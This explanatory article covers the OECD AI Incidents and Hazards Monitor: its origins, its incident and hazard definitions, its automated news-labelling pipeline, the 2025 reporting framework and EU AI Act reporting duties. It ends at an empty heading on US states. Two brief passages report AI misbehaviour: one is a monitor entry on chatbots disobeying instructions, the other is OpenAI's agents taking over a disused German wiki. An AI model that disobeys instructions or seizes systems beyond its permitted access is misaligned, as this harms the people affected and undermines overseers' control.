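# The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

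## Where the monitor came from and what it counts, 2022 to 2024

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database of events in which artificial intelligence harmed someone or could have done so. Software scans world news every day for such events and labels each one by country, industry, type of harm and other criteria. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, launched the database in November 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor and later added "Hazards" to the name.

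The OECD does research, settles common definitions and issues recommendations that governments apply at home, but it cannot regulate AI companies. In May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In 2020 the OECD opened the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), a website with data on AI trends and on the AI policies of almost 70 countries. AIM is part of that site. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was also founded in 2020, with fifteen members including India, Japan, the United States and the European Union. It merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, two months after the OECD published the definitions AIM uses. GPAI now has 46 member countries besides the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

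### Why governments wanted a shared record

By 2022 several jurisdictions were drafting rules that would require or encourage companies to report AI failures. If each defined "incident" differently, nobody could add up or compare the reports. Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) write in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* that the OECD acted when it did so that governments could align their terms before the schemes took effect. They also wanted regulators and companies to learn from harms that had already happened in other countries.

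The OECD's *AI Incidents* points out that many AI failures never become public. In 2023, nobody had a consistent method for recording those that did. The OECD started with cases in the media because they were available, although it described them as "only the tip of the iceberg".

Perset and colleagues list several goals for a common definition, including clear criteria, so that similar events get the same label, and flexibility, so that each country can fit the definition to its own law. The OECD never fully resolved the tension between these two goals, and that tension explains much of the final wording.

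### From workshops to launch, 2022 and 2023

OECD experts had been discussing AI incidents since 2020, but serious drafting began in 2022. On 29 March, Singapore held an industry dialogue on a global incident tracker with Google, Microsoft, the transport company Grab and several banks. In July the OECD showed its experts a "strawman" definition, a first draft intended for criticism. Participants in two informal workshops, on 19 July and 11 August, critiqued the draft. They included officials from the European Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as people from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public database to which anyone can submit cases for editors to review.

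The AI Incident Database (AIID) was already working on a similar problem. It reported that the non-profit behind it, the Responsible AI Collaborative, was advising the OECD on a two-tier scheme that separated harms from risks. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper from the AIID, also credits the OECD's drafting with shaping its definitions.

According to notes from the workshops, participants warned that the chain of causes behind an AI harm may be hard to prove, and they asked for guidance on the difference between causing an incident, nearly causing one and contributing to one. They agreed that harm should include violations of rights such as privacy, though some doubted that anyone could reliably identify incidents that way, since a violation may leave no tangible damage. Some thought it impractical to seek broad agreement on a short definition of "harm"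 and preferred a procedure for judging each case. The notes also record a worry that a strict definition of AI would exclude programs that trade cryptocurrency on their own without using any recognised AI technique, however much damage they did.

In November 2022 the OECD's secretariat took a concept note to the Working Party on AI Governance, a committee of national delegates that the OECD had created that March. The note proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which it provisionally defined as events in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights.

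The OECD formally set up its Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023 to work in parallel on the monitor and a reporting framework, which included the definitions. The four co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute. Governments nominate some of the group's members, international organisations send others, and the OECD invites outside specialists, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023). The OECD called the monitor a "reality check" on the definitions. It would show the drafters whether real events fit the categories before governments wrote those categories into law.

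The group's first substantial product was the stocktaking paper by Perset and colleagues, which the OECD published on 27 October 2023. It drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws from AI and other fields, a count that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, give. Nearly all of them start from harm. Beyond that, the word "incident" turns out to mean very different things:

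- In aviation law, an incident is an occurrence short of an accident that affects, or could affect, the safety of a flight. No harm need follow.
- On the international scale for nuclear events, incidents fill the levels up to 3, and anything from level 4 upwards is an accident.
- In NIST's cybersecurity framework, an incident is an event that has had an impact on an organisation and calls for a response.

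The OECD reserved "incident" for harm that has happened, which is close to the word's use in cybersecurity and far from its use in aviation. It took "hazard", its term for potential harm, from product and industrial safety.

The expert group's early scale ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. The experts then dropped the separate near-miss step and counted near misses as hazards, because they saw no objective way to determine when an event had come close to causing harm. Severity was also hard to define. Perset and colleagues note that a severity scale risks being vague without numbers, but that adding them requires arbitrary cut-offs, and a loss of a given number of dollars does not mean the same thing in every country.

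The OECD announced a beta version of AIM in the same week as the stocktaking paper and formally launched it two weeks later. The OECD's *2023*, a review of that year's work, places the launch at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on global governance held on 10 and 11 November (Paris Peace Forum, 2023). The most likely time is the morning of Friday 10 November. The programme entry for a panel that day, the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Governance* (2023), includes AI incident reporting among the themes and lists two relevant speakers: Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI unit, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The entry does not mention AIM by name, so the exact day is an inference.

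The OECD credits Dhar's foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, with supporting the monitor, but how much the foundation gave for it is less clear. The foundation's *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI* includes $250,000 for OECD.AI for "global AI policy and global indicators work", which may or may not cover the monitor.

### The definitions of May 2024

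AIM went live before its definitions were final. An OECD committee approved them on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published them on 6 May.

These definitions rest on an earlier definition of an "AI system", which member countries revised in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD includes knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning, so a diagnostic program built from rules that doctors wrote can qualify, as can a chatbot.

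An AI incident can be a single event, a series of events or a "circumstance". It counts as an incident if developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or other harm to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
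- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and its definition lists the same harms. Perset and Aranda add three more terms for severity, making five in all.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | One of the four harms could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
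| AI incident | One of the four harms has happened |
| Serious AI incident | Someone has died, or the harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment is serious, or the disruption to infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a whole community or society and may strain or exceed its own means of coping |

The more severe categories are subsets of the milder ones, so every disaster is also a serious incident and an incident. A hazard becomes an incident only if it harms somebody or something, no matter how dangerous it is.

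Much of the scheme's breadth comes from the "key clarifications" that Perset and Aranda attach. "Use" covers uses the maker never intended and misuse, whether deliberate or accidental, so a fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner has produced an AI incident even though the software worked correctly. Harm can also occur during development, before release; for example, training a model on proprietary information might infringe copyright. Failures that arise when two AI systems interact also count, and harm to health includes harm to mental health.

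The clarifications also define the third and fourth harms broadly. The rights category includes damage to a person's reputation, hate speech, misinformation and disinformation. The property category includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation. Harm to an election counts as harm to critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and as harm to communities elsewhere. Together, the four categories seem to cover almost any bad outcome that a newspaper would report.

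### One case through the scheme

An invented case shows how the labels work. A hospital installs a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool's training data contained few very old people, and it ranks very old patients with infections too low.

A flaw in a tool that ranks patients is a hazard even before anyone is harmed. Perset and colleagues give poor training data as an example of a hazard. The flaw is a serious hazard from the first day, because a low ranking for a patient with sepsis could plausibly lead to death. If the tool could at worst make people with sprained wrists wait longer, the flaw would be a hazard but not a serious one.

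If a tool that ranks patients puts an 85-year-old woman near the bottom of its list, but a nurse notices her fever and a doctor treats her in time, the event is a near miss, which AIM's definitions count as a hazard. The 2022 drafts defined a near miss more narrowly, as an event in which circumstance, rather than a safety measure, prevented the harm. Under that definition, this event would not have been a near miss if the nurse's duties included checking the rankings. The 2024 text requires only that the event could have led to an incident.

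A month later, nobody notices the tool's ranking error. A man waits five hours, the infection spreads, and he needs an extra week in hospital before he recovers. This is an AI incident even though the tool harmed him only indirectly, through staff who followed its ranking. Whether it is a serious incident depends on how the country interprets "serious harm". When another patient dies after the same error, that is clearly a serious AI incident. A disaster would require much greater harm, for example if every hospital in a region used the tool during an epidemic and its bad rankings helped overwhelm the health service.

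The labels apply to individual events, so the error the nurse caught remains a hazard even after the death. But if ranking old people too low is unlawful age discrimination, the ranking breached the woman's rights on the night the nurse saved her. Such a breach is one of the four harms, so her near miss would have been an incident from the start.

It is also unclear how many incidents the hospital has had. The definition allows for a "series of events", so the injury and the death could share one record or have one each. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

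### How far the wording reaches

The 2022 concept note described AI that "caused" harm. By 2024 the OECD had changed the wording to "directly or indirectly leads to", which also appears in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, one of the models Perset and Aranda name. The newer wording requires a much weaker link between the AI and the harm, and the definitions don't limit how indirect that link can be. For instance, the OECD's announcement of the beta version gives examples of harmful outcomes that include algorithms influencing how people vote and unemployment in sectors where AI takes over skilled work.

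Under the definitions, harm can also count as an AI incident even if it would have happened without the AI. If a swindler has a chatbot write emails he could easily have written himself, and a victim pays, that is still an AI incident. This is sensible for learning and prevention, since the hospital should study the man's injury even if tired staff share the blame. But it is a problem for counting. As AI use spreads, AI will play some minor part in more and more ordinary harms, so the number of incidents can rise even if AI hasn't made anything worse.

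The phrase "could plausibly lead to" is even looser. In 2023 Perset and colleagues suggested "a high probability" of a serious incident as the test for a serious hazard. The final text requires only plausibility, at both levels of severity, and a clarification adds that AI-related risks are hazards to the extent that they could lead to incidents. On that reading, a researcher's warning about an unreleased model might qualify as a hazard.

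*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) credits the OECD with covering events that precede harm, as other security-critical sectors do, but objects that its wording differs from the definitions those sectors use. The paper proposes its own scheme, with what it calls "a clearer algorithm" for deciding what counts. The criticism is fair, though it matters more for the proposed regime, in which a government agency must act on every report and false alarms waste investigators' time. A public database can tolerate some false alarms, but they make its hazard total a less reliable measure of how often the world came close to harm.

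*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that AIM's filters also let through composite narratives, stories that explain a general pattern, and accounts of possible vulnerabilities, none of which describes a discrete incident. Software errors may account for part of this. The loose definition may too, because it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and a general pattern is arguably a circumstance.

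The OECD also draws the line between hazard and incident differently from the AIID. The AIID counts near harm as an incident, as in its Incident 8, which concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Under the OECD's definitions, a car that runs a red light and hits nobody is a hazard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the AIID will align its separate category of "issues", meaning harms that have yet to occur, with the OECD's hazards. Unless the AIID also moves its near misses into that category, the two databases will still classify them differently.

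The OECD left much of this open on purpose. Perset and Aranda write that the definitions should work across borders while each jurisdiction decides which incidents and hazards it wants to address. They call seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave its thresholds for later discussion. A stricter text would probably have taken much longer or failed, because the member countries do not even agree on whether an election is critical infrastructure. The drawback is that two governments can both adopt the OECD's definitions and still count differently, since each can settle the doubtful cases in its own law. AIM has no such law to apply and covers every country at once, so each news story needs a single label. The OECD left that labeling to software.

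## How a news story becomes an entry, 2023 to 2026

AIM gets its stories from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into a "news event" and tags the event with concepts such as "facial recognition". AIM receives only the events with an AI tag, so a harm can't enter the database if no outlet covered it or if the coverage never touched on AI.

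The OECD gives conflicting figures for the size of this news supply. When it announced the beta version in 2023, it described 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes the method used since November 2024, gives 150,000 articles a day. *Event Registry data*, an OECD note on the older software, gives the same figure but counts only articles in English. Perhaps someone confused sources with articles, or perhaps the lower figure covers only English.

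### The first version, November 2023 to November 2024

For its first year, AIM ran on what the OECD calls traditional machine learning, meaning programs trained on labelled examples to do one narrow task. The software first picked out the names of people, companies, products and places in an article. It then estimated the probability that a sentence containing two of these names described an AI incident involving both. The OECD's example is a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to stop at a junction and killed a 22-year-old. "Tesla" and "Autopilot" form one matching pair, and "Autopilot" and the victim's name form another. The classifier that estimated these probabilities used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that encodes text as numbers but is not a chatbot.

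A second model used the matching sentence and the two after it to assign a severity, a type of harm and the groups harmed. "Hazard" was one of the four severity levels. The working definition was looser than the one the OECD adopted in 2024. It covered "deviations from expected performance" and counted even a simple statistical formula for credit scoring as AI.

*Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by researchers who helped build the system, describes it as fully automatic. By the end of August 2024, the system had collected 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 articles, going back to 2014. The researchers searched for Slovenia and found two entries. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions and came up only because an article had compared the company's electricity use with Slovenia's.

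When the OECD tested this version on sentences held back from training, 89% of those the software flagged as incidents really were incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the real ones (its recall). It scored lower on the later labels, with 76% on severity, 67% on the groups harmed and 57% on the type of harm.

Even the 89% is hard to apply to daily use, because 245 of the 339 test sentences described real incidents, whereas incidents are rare in the news. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI stories describe real incidents, and the software finds 90% of them and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. It would list 18 real incidents and about 20 false ones, so roughly half of its entries would be wrong. The actual rate of false acceptances on ordinary news could be higher or lower than 2%. The published scores imply that the software wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 test sentences that did not describe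 incidents, but the OECD had deliberately picked those to resemble incidents.

### The language-model pipeline

In November 2024 the OECD switched to OpenAI's large language models. Each day the new software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning", "generative AI" or "self-driving car". About 1,000 of these reach the first model, GPT-4o mini, which reads Event Registry's short summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Using the more expensive model for only some of the events saves money, but any event that the smaller model wrongly discards never reaches the larger one.

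The two models then repeat the process on every article in the event, using the article's content instead of the summary. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one. For example, GPT-4o might label an event an incident because its summary mentions a crash involving a delivery robot. If one of the event's three articles describes an injured pedestrian and the other two report only that the robot nearly hit someone, the articles are labeled one incident and two hazards, so the event becomes a hazard.

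The OECD does not explain how it breaks ties. It is also unclear what happens when two of an event's articles are unrelated and the third describes an incident. Under the majority rule, the event should drop out. But the OECD also says that an event counts as unrelated if none of its articles describes an incident or hazard, which suggests that a single such article could keep it in.

Voting also corrects fewer errors than it would if the model's mistakes were independent. If they were, and the model mislabelled one article in ten, a majority of three would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But articles about one event often repeat the same agency report, and the same model labels all of them. If it misreads a phrase that all three articles share, it mislabels all three, and the vote doesn't correct the error.

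Next, a third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as country, severity and type of harm. The software gives it three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The older software took the headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). Ranking within countries gives a leading Serbian newspaper a better chance against a large American one. The model writes all this when the entry first goes online, so the summary may miss facts that emerge later.

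The last step looks for duplicates. The software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these examples use two. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which would suggest unrelated texts.

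For each new event, the software finds the ten existing summaries that score as most similar, then uses o3-mini to check whether any of them describes the same event. This check is needed because separate events, such as two voice-cloning frauds in different towns, may have almost identical summaries.

The process runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, which gives newspapers time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the coverage. The software adds new articles to an existing event for four days. The OECD warns that any later article is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The duplicate check should catch some of these cases, but a report on a trial may look very different from the first report of the crime. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that coverage often continues for months or years, and concludes that the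 four-day window probably splits single incidents across several entries.

The OECD is also re-labelling the entries it collected before November 2024 with the new method. This appears to have removed or merged several thousand of them. The monitor had 12,883 entries in August 2024, and adding just ten a day would have brought the total above 18,000 by the spring of 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* put the total at 14,530 in the first half of that year.

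### Changes since the published method

The OECD had published its description of the pipeline by September 2025. The text was identical in late 2026 and still described the re-labelling as under way. The reasons the software prints beside its labels show that the software changed in that time.

| Period | Classifier | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to November 2024 | RoBERTa, trained on labelled sentences | AI incident or not, with hazard as a severity level |
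| From November 2024, as published | GPT-4o mini, then GPT-4o | Incident, hazard, unrelated |
| By March 2026 | Not published | "Complementary information" added |
| By November 2026 | Not published | "Beneficial use" added |

The earlier addition appears in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), a March entry. Judging by the printed reasons, "complementary information" means an update on a past incident or a response to one, such as a new law. "Beneficial use" seems to mean AI that prevents harm from another source. Both classes probably keep out stories that the three-class version might have forced into "hazard". The OECD has not announced when it added them or whether it still uses the same models. It had already changed or added at least one step after the November 2024 switch, because OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January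 2025.

The published method also contradicts itself on output, giving around 10 new incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a total of about 18,935 on 12 November 2026, some 4,400 more than at a count in the first half of the year. That is an increase of roughly 20 to 33 a day, depending on the date of the earlier count. The figure of 30 therefore looks closer to current practice, although re-labelling may also have changed the total.

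### One entry: the forged bid for Touchstone Exploration

On 10 November 2026 a British court gave Christopher Woolcott a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, for staging a fake £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company. The sentence appears in the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026), a statement from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. AIM's entry has the title "Fraudster Uses ChatGPT to Forge £154m Fake Takeover Bid in UK". A summary of two sentences explains that Woolcott used ChatGPT to produce forged documents and false identities. Below it are the labels:

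| Field | What it records | Label in this entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The OECD principles at stake | Accountability; robustness and digital security |
| Industries | The sector concerned | Financial and insurance services |
| Affected stakeholders | Who was harmed | Business |
| Harm types | The kind of harm | Economic/property |
| Business function | The activity the AI served | Other |
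| Autonomy level | How far the AI acted without a person | No-action autonomy (human support) |
| AI system task | What the AI did | Content generation |

The autonomy label fits, because ChatGPT wrote text and Woolcott decided what to do with it. Entries from the same week about AI that acts on its own have the label "high-action autonomy". Some entries leave fields blank, including the country in a few cases. This entry's date, 10 November, is the date of the sentencing, not the fraud, so anyone counting crimes by month would put it in the wrong month.

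The entry gives a short machine-written reason under the heading "Why's our monitor labelling this an incident or hazard?" In this case, the reason given is that ChatGPT's role was central and "directly led to financial harm and legal consequences", but the next sentence describes the damage to investors as only "potential". According to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*, Woolcott owned Touchstone shares and would have gained from a price rise if the bid "had been announced to the market", which suggests that the bid was never announced.

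In the current version, each linked article on an entry's page also has a reason, so readers can check the individual votes. For example, the March 2026 entry on disobedient chatbots includes a Greek article with an explanation in English. These reasons let an outsider find a mistake without guessing at the model's logic, though a written reason may not reflect how the model actually reached its label.

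Visitors can search by concept and filter by date, country, industry, AI principle, severity, type of harm and affected group. The first version also had a "future threats only" checkbox. Visitors can now show incidents, hazards or both. The charts plot entries over time, as a count or as a percentage of all AI news events. The percentage helps distinguish a rise in reported harm from a general rise in news about AI.

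At least in 2024, the bulk download left out the "affected stakeholders" field, so Ledford's study of harm to workers had to rely on searches through the website. The "workers" label also didn't distinguish people whose jobs AI had changed from engineers under pressure to build it.

The OECD marks the summaries and reasons as AI-generated, and three years after the launch it still calls AIM a beta version. It warns that it "does not independently verify" the accuracy or completeness of the outside news it uses, and that listing a story is not an endorsement. It also asks readers not to report AIM's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. An entry therefore shows only that news outlets reported something and that a model labelled it.

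### How accurate the labels are

The OECD appears to have published no accuracy test for the language-model pipeline. GPT-4o is much better at interpreting text than the 2019 model it replaced, so the new labels are probably better, but nobody outside the OECD can tell by how much.

Other projects that label AI incidents automatically have published such tests. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset drawn from news, reports 95.5% precision and 97.2% recall for identifying AI risks, on a sample of 2,000. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), human reviewers labelled incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. The team compared seven models' labels with the settled ones and rewrote its prompts where a model agreed with them much less than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

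The evidence about AIM itself is indirect. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that its automated method often records affected groups inconsistently, especially when the harm is complex or news reports give little detail. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues did not rely on AIM's labels alone, but had a language model screen the reports again and keep only those in which harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it. This left 6,129 incidents from AIM, compared with the 9,218 that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* had counted earlier in the year. The difference is not an error rate, because the team also merged duplicates, moved some records to matching incidents from other databases and left out events before 2016.

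Allmendinger and colleagues checked their machine-generated labels for 100 incidents against a human coder's. The OECD could cheaply run a test of that size on AIM. It would be most useful for hazards, where the definition gives the model the least guidance.

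## The 2025 reporting framework and the laws that require reports

The OECD wanted companies, officials and members of the public to report incidents directly, in addition to those AIM finds in the news, so it needed an agreed set of questions. The expert group discussed drafts at four meetings in 2024, GPAI approved the text that December, and the OECD published it in February 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information that a report should or may contain. Using the list is voluntary, but a government can build it into a compulsory scheme, add its own questions, and decide what to do with the answers.

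### From 88 candidate items to 29

The drafters took candidate items from four sources: the OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls, and AIM. They sorted 88 candidates into eight groups, which they call dimensions, and kept 29. Ten of these, such as the country and the affected group, are "recurrent", meaning at least three of the four sources already used them. The other 19 are "complementary" items, which the drafters added because the recurrent ones left out important information, such as who is making the report or how much money the victims lost.

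| Dimension | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The framework cut technical information the most, keeping four of 25 candidate items about training data and the model. Three of the four are checkboxes with room for a short explanation. This suits a form that anyone can fill in, because a victim of a faulty system can rarely describe its training data. An investigator who wants to know why the system failed will need much more, and Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may have to ask developers for it separately.

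The test for recurrent items is also weaker than it sounds. Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, so an item could pass without appearing in any source outside the OECD.

### The seven mandatory items

A report must contain:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material, such as documents or links;
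- the severity, on the OECD's scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

Everything else is optional, including the name of the AI system, the organisation that developed or deployed it, the date and the country. A report can therefore be complete without identifying which product failed, or when or where it failed.

There is a good case for a short form because Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, and every compulsory question gives people another reason to give up. People also often can't know the answer. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn which company built it, so requiring a name would encourage guessing. Authorities that need more information can make more questions compulsory in their own versions.

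This argument is strong for the system and its developer but much weaker for the date and the country. Most people who know about an incident know roughly when and where it happened. Analysts need dates to plot trends, and a government can't find its own cases if reports omit the country. Missing details also make duplicate reports harder to spot, which is already a problem for AIM. A better design might make all four items compulsory and accept "unknown" as an answer. The form would take barely longer to fill in, and analysts could tell a reporter who didn't know from one who skipped the question.

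The item on how the AI is related to the incident offers six categories, and a reporter can tick several. Three are direct: the AI caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. The other three are indirect: human error, failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last category covers both a doctor who accepts a tool's wrong advice and a person who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. Better training might help the doctor but won't stop the deliberate misuse. A reporter can explain the difference in a text box, but a count of ticked boxes won't show it.

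### A real case on the form

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with a fraud. Scammers used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that the actor Brad Pitt was interested in her. They asked for small sums at first, then larger ones, until she had paid €830,000. The OECD does not fill in its form for this case, but the seven mandatory answers might look like this:

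| Mandatory item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Scammers posing as Brad Pitt take €830,000 from a woman |
| Description | The scammers used fake videos and images of the actor to win her trust, then asked for money in growing amounts |
| How the AI is related | Intentional misuse; also a contributing factor, because the images helped to persuade her |
| Submitter | The victim, as "an affected stakeholder", or an outsider who knows about the case |
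| Supporting material | The images and videos, her messages, bank records, news reports |
| Severity | Incident, or serious incident if the loss counts as serious harm to property |
| Harm type | Economic/property; psychological |

The severity answer is a judgement call, because the OECD sets no amount at which a loss becomes serious. The type of link to the AI is also a judgement call, because this case fits reasonably well under both "intentional misuse", which the OECD classes as an indirect link, and "contributing factor", which it classes as a direct one.

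The OECD's account of the scam contains enough information to answer all seven questions, even though it omits the country, the exact date and the name of the software. A government could learn from such a report that deepfakes help romance fraudsters, but not whether the same image generator had been used in many other frauds. It would need to know that before approaching the company that makes the generator.

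The OECD planned to let people use the form to add incidents to AIM or complete existing entries. Both OECD texts describe this open submission as a future step. Perset and colleagues expected it to test the framework on real reports and make AIM's data more representative. They also encouraged national authorities to try the framework and wanted AIM to label its news stories with the framework's items. The AIM entry on the forged bid for Touchstone Exploration already uses several of these items, including the autonomy level and the business function.

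### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires reports only of a "serious incident", which it defines much as the OECD defines a "serious AI incident". The EU definition leaves out harm to communities and does not name labour or intellectual property rights. It also covers any infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, whereas the OECD definition covers only serious infringements.

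The two schemes differ much more in who reports. Anyone could use the OECD's form. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the law's text as of July 2026, places the duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly the companies that put them on the market. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider reports to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the AI probably played a causal role, and at the latest:

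- 15 days after it learns of the incident, in most cases;
- 10 days after, if someone has died;
- 2 days after, if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several EU countries.

A provider that is short of time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence.

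This leaves out a lot, probably including the Brad Pitt scam. An ordinary image generator is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so its maker would not have to report the scam under Article 73, even if the victim's loss was serious.

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on the definition by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), but had not published a final version by the summer of 2026.

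The draft settles some questions that the OECD left open. It treats an AI failure as a cause only if the harm would probably not have happened without it. If a swindler uses chatbot emails that he could have written himself, the fraud meets the OECD's definition but would fail this test. Under the draft, the reporting duty also covers only harm from a system's intended use or from misuse that its maker could reasonably foresee. It covers infringements of rights only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale.

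The draft is quite strict on health. It counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm, so the harm to the man whom the invented hospital's tool ranked too low would qualify. But if the ranking tool is legally a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the EU's separate rules for medical devices cover reports of injuries.

In the draft, the European Commission says it seeks to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", and it quotes the OECD's definitions in a footnote. But the two use the word "incident" differently. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime, even when no one is harmed, and these become serious and reportable only if they lead to harm. The OECD does not count harmless downtime as an incident. Anyone merging the two sets of records would first have to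 sort them by harm.

### When the EU duties start

The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). An amending law published on 24 July 2026 then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

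It is less clear whether the EU also postponed the reporting duty in Article 73. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes incident reporting as part of the high-risk regime whose start the EU moved. The second reading seems more practical, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, and a company can hardly report under a category that does not yet apply to it. But a cautious provider of AI for regulated products would not want to rely on that reading.

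Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty, which the delay did not affect. Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. The Commission published a template for reporting these incidents in November 2025.

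A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the AI Act's reporting rules. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that under the code, companies should consider near misses when they reassess their risks, whereas the Act doesn't mention near misses. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to report doubtful cases. Hennis describes one such case, in which OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a disused German wiki, although there was no obvious serious harm.

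### California, New York and Washington

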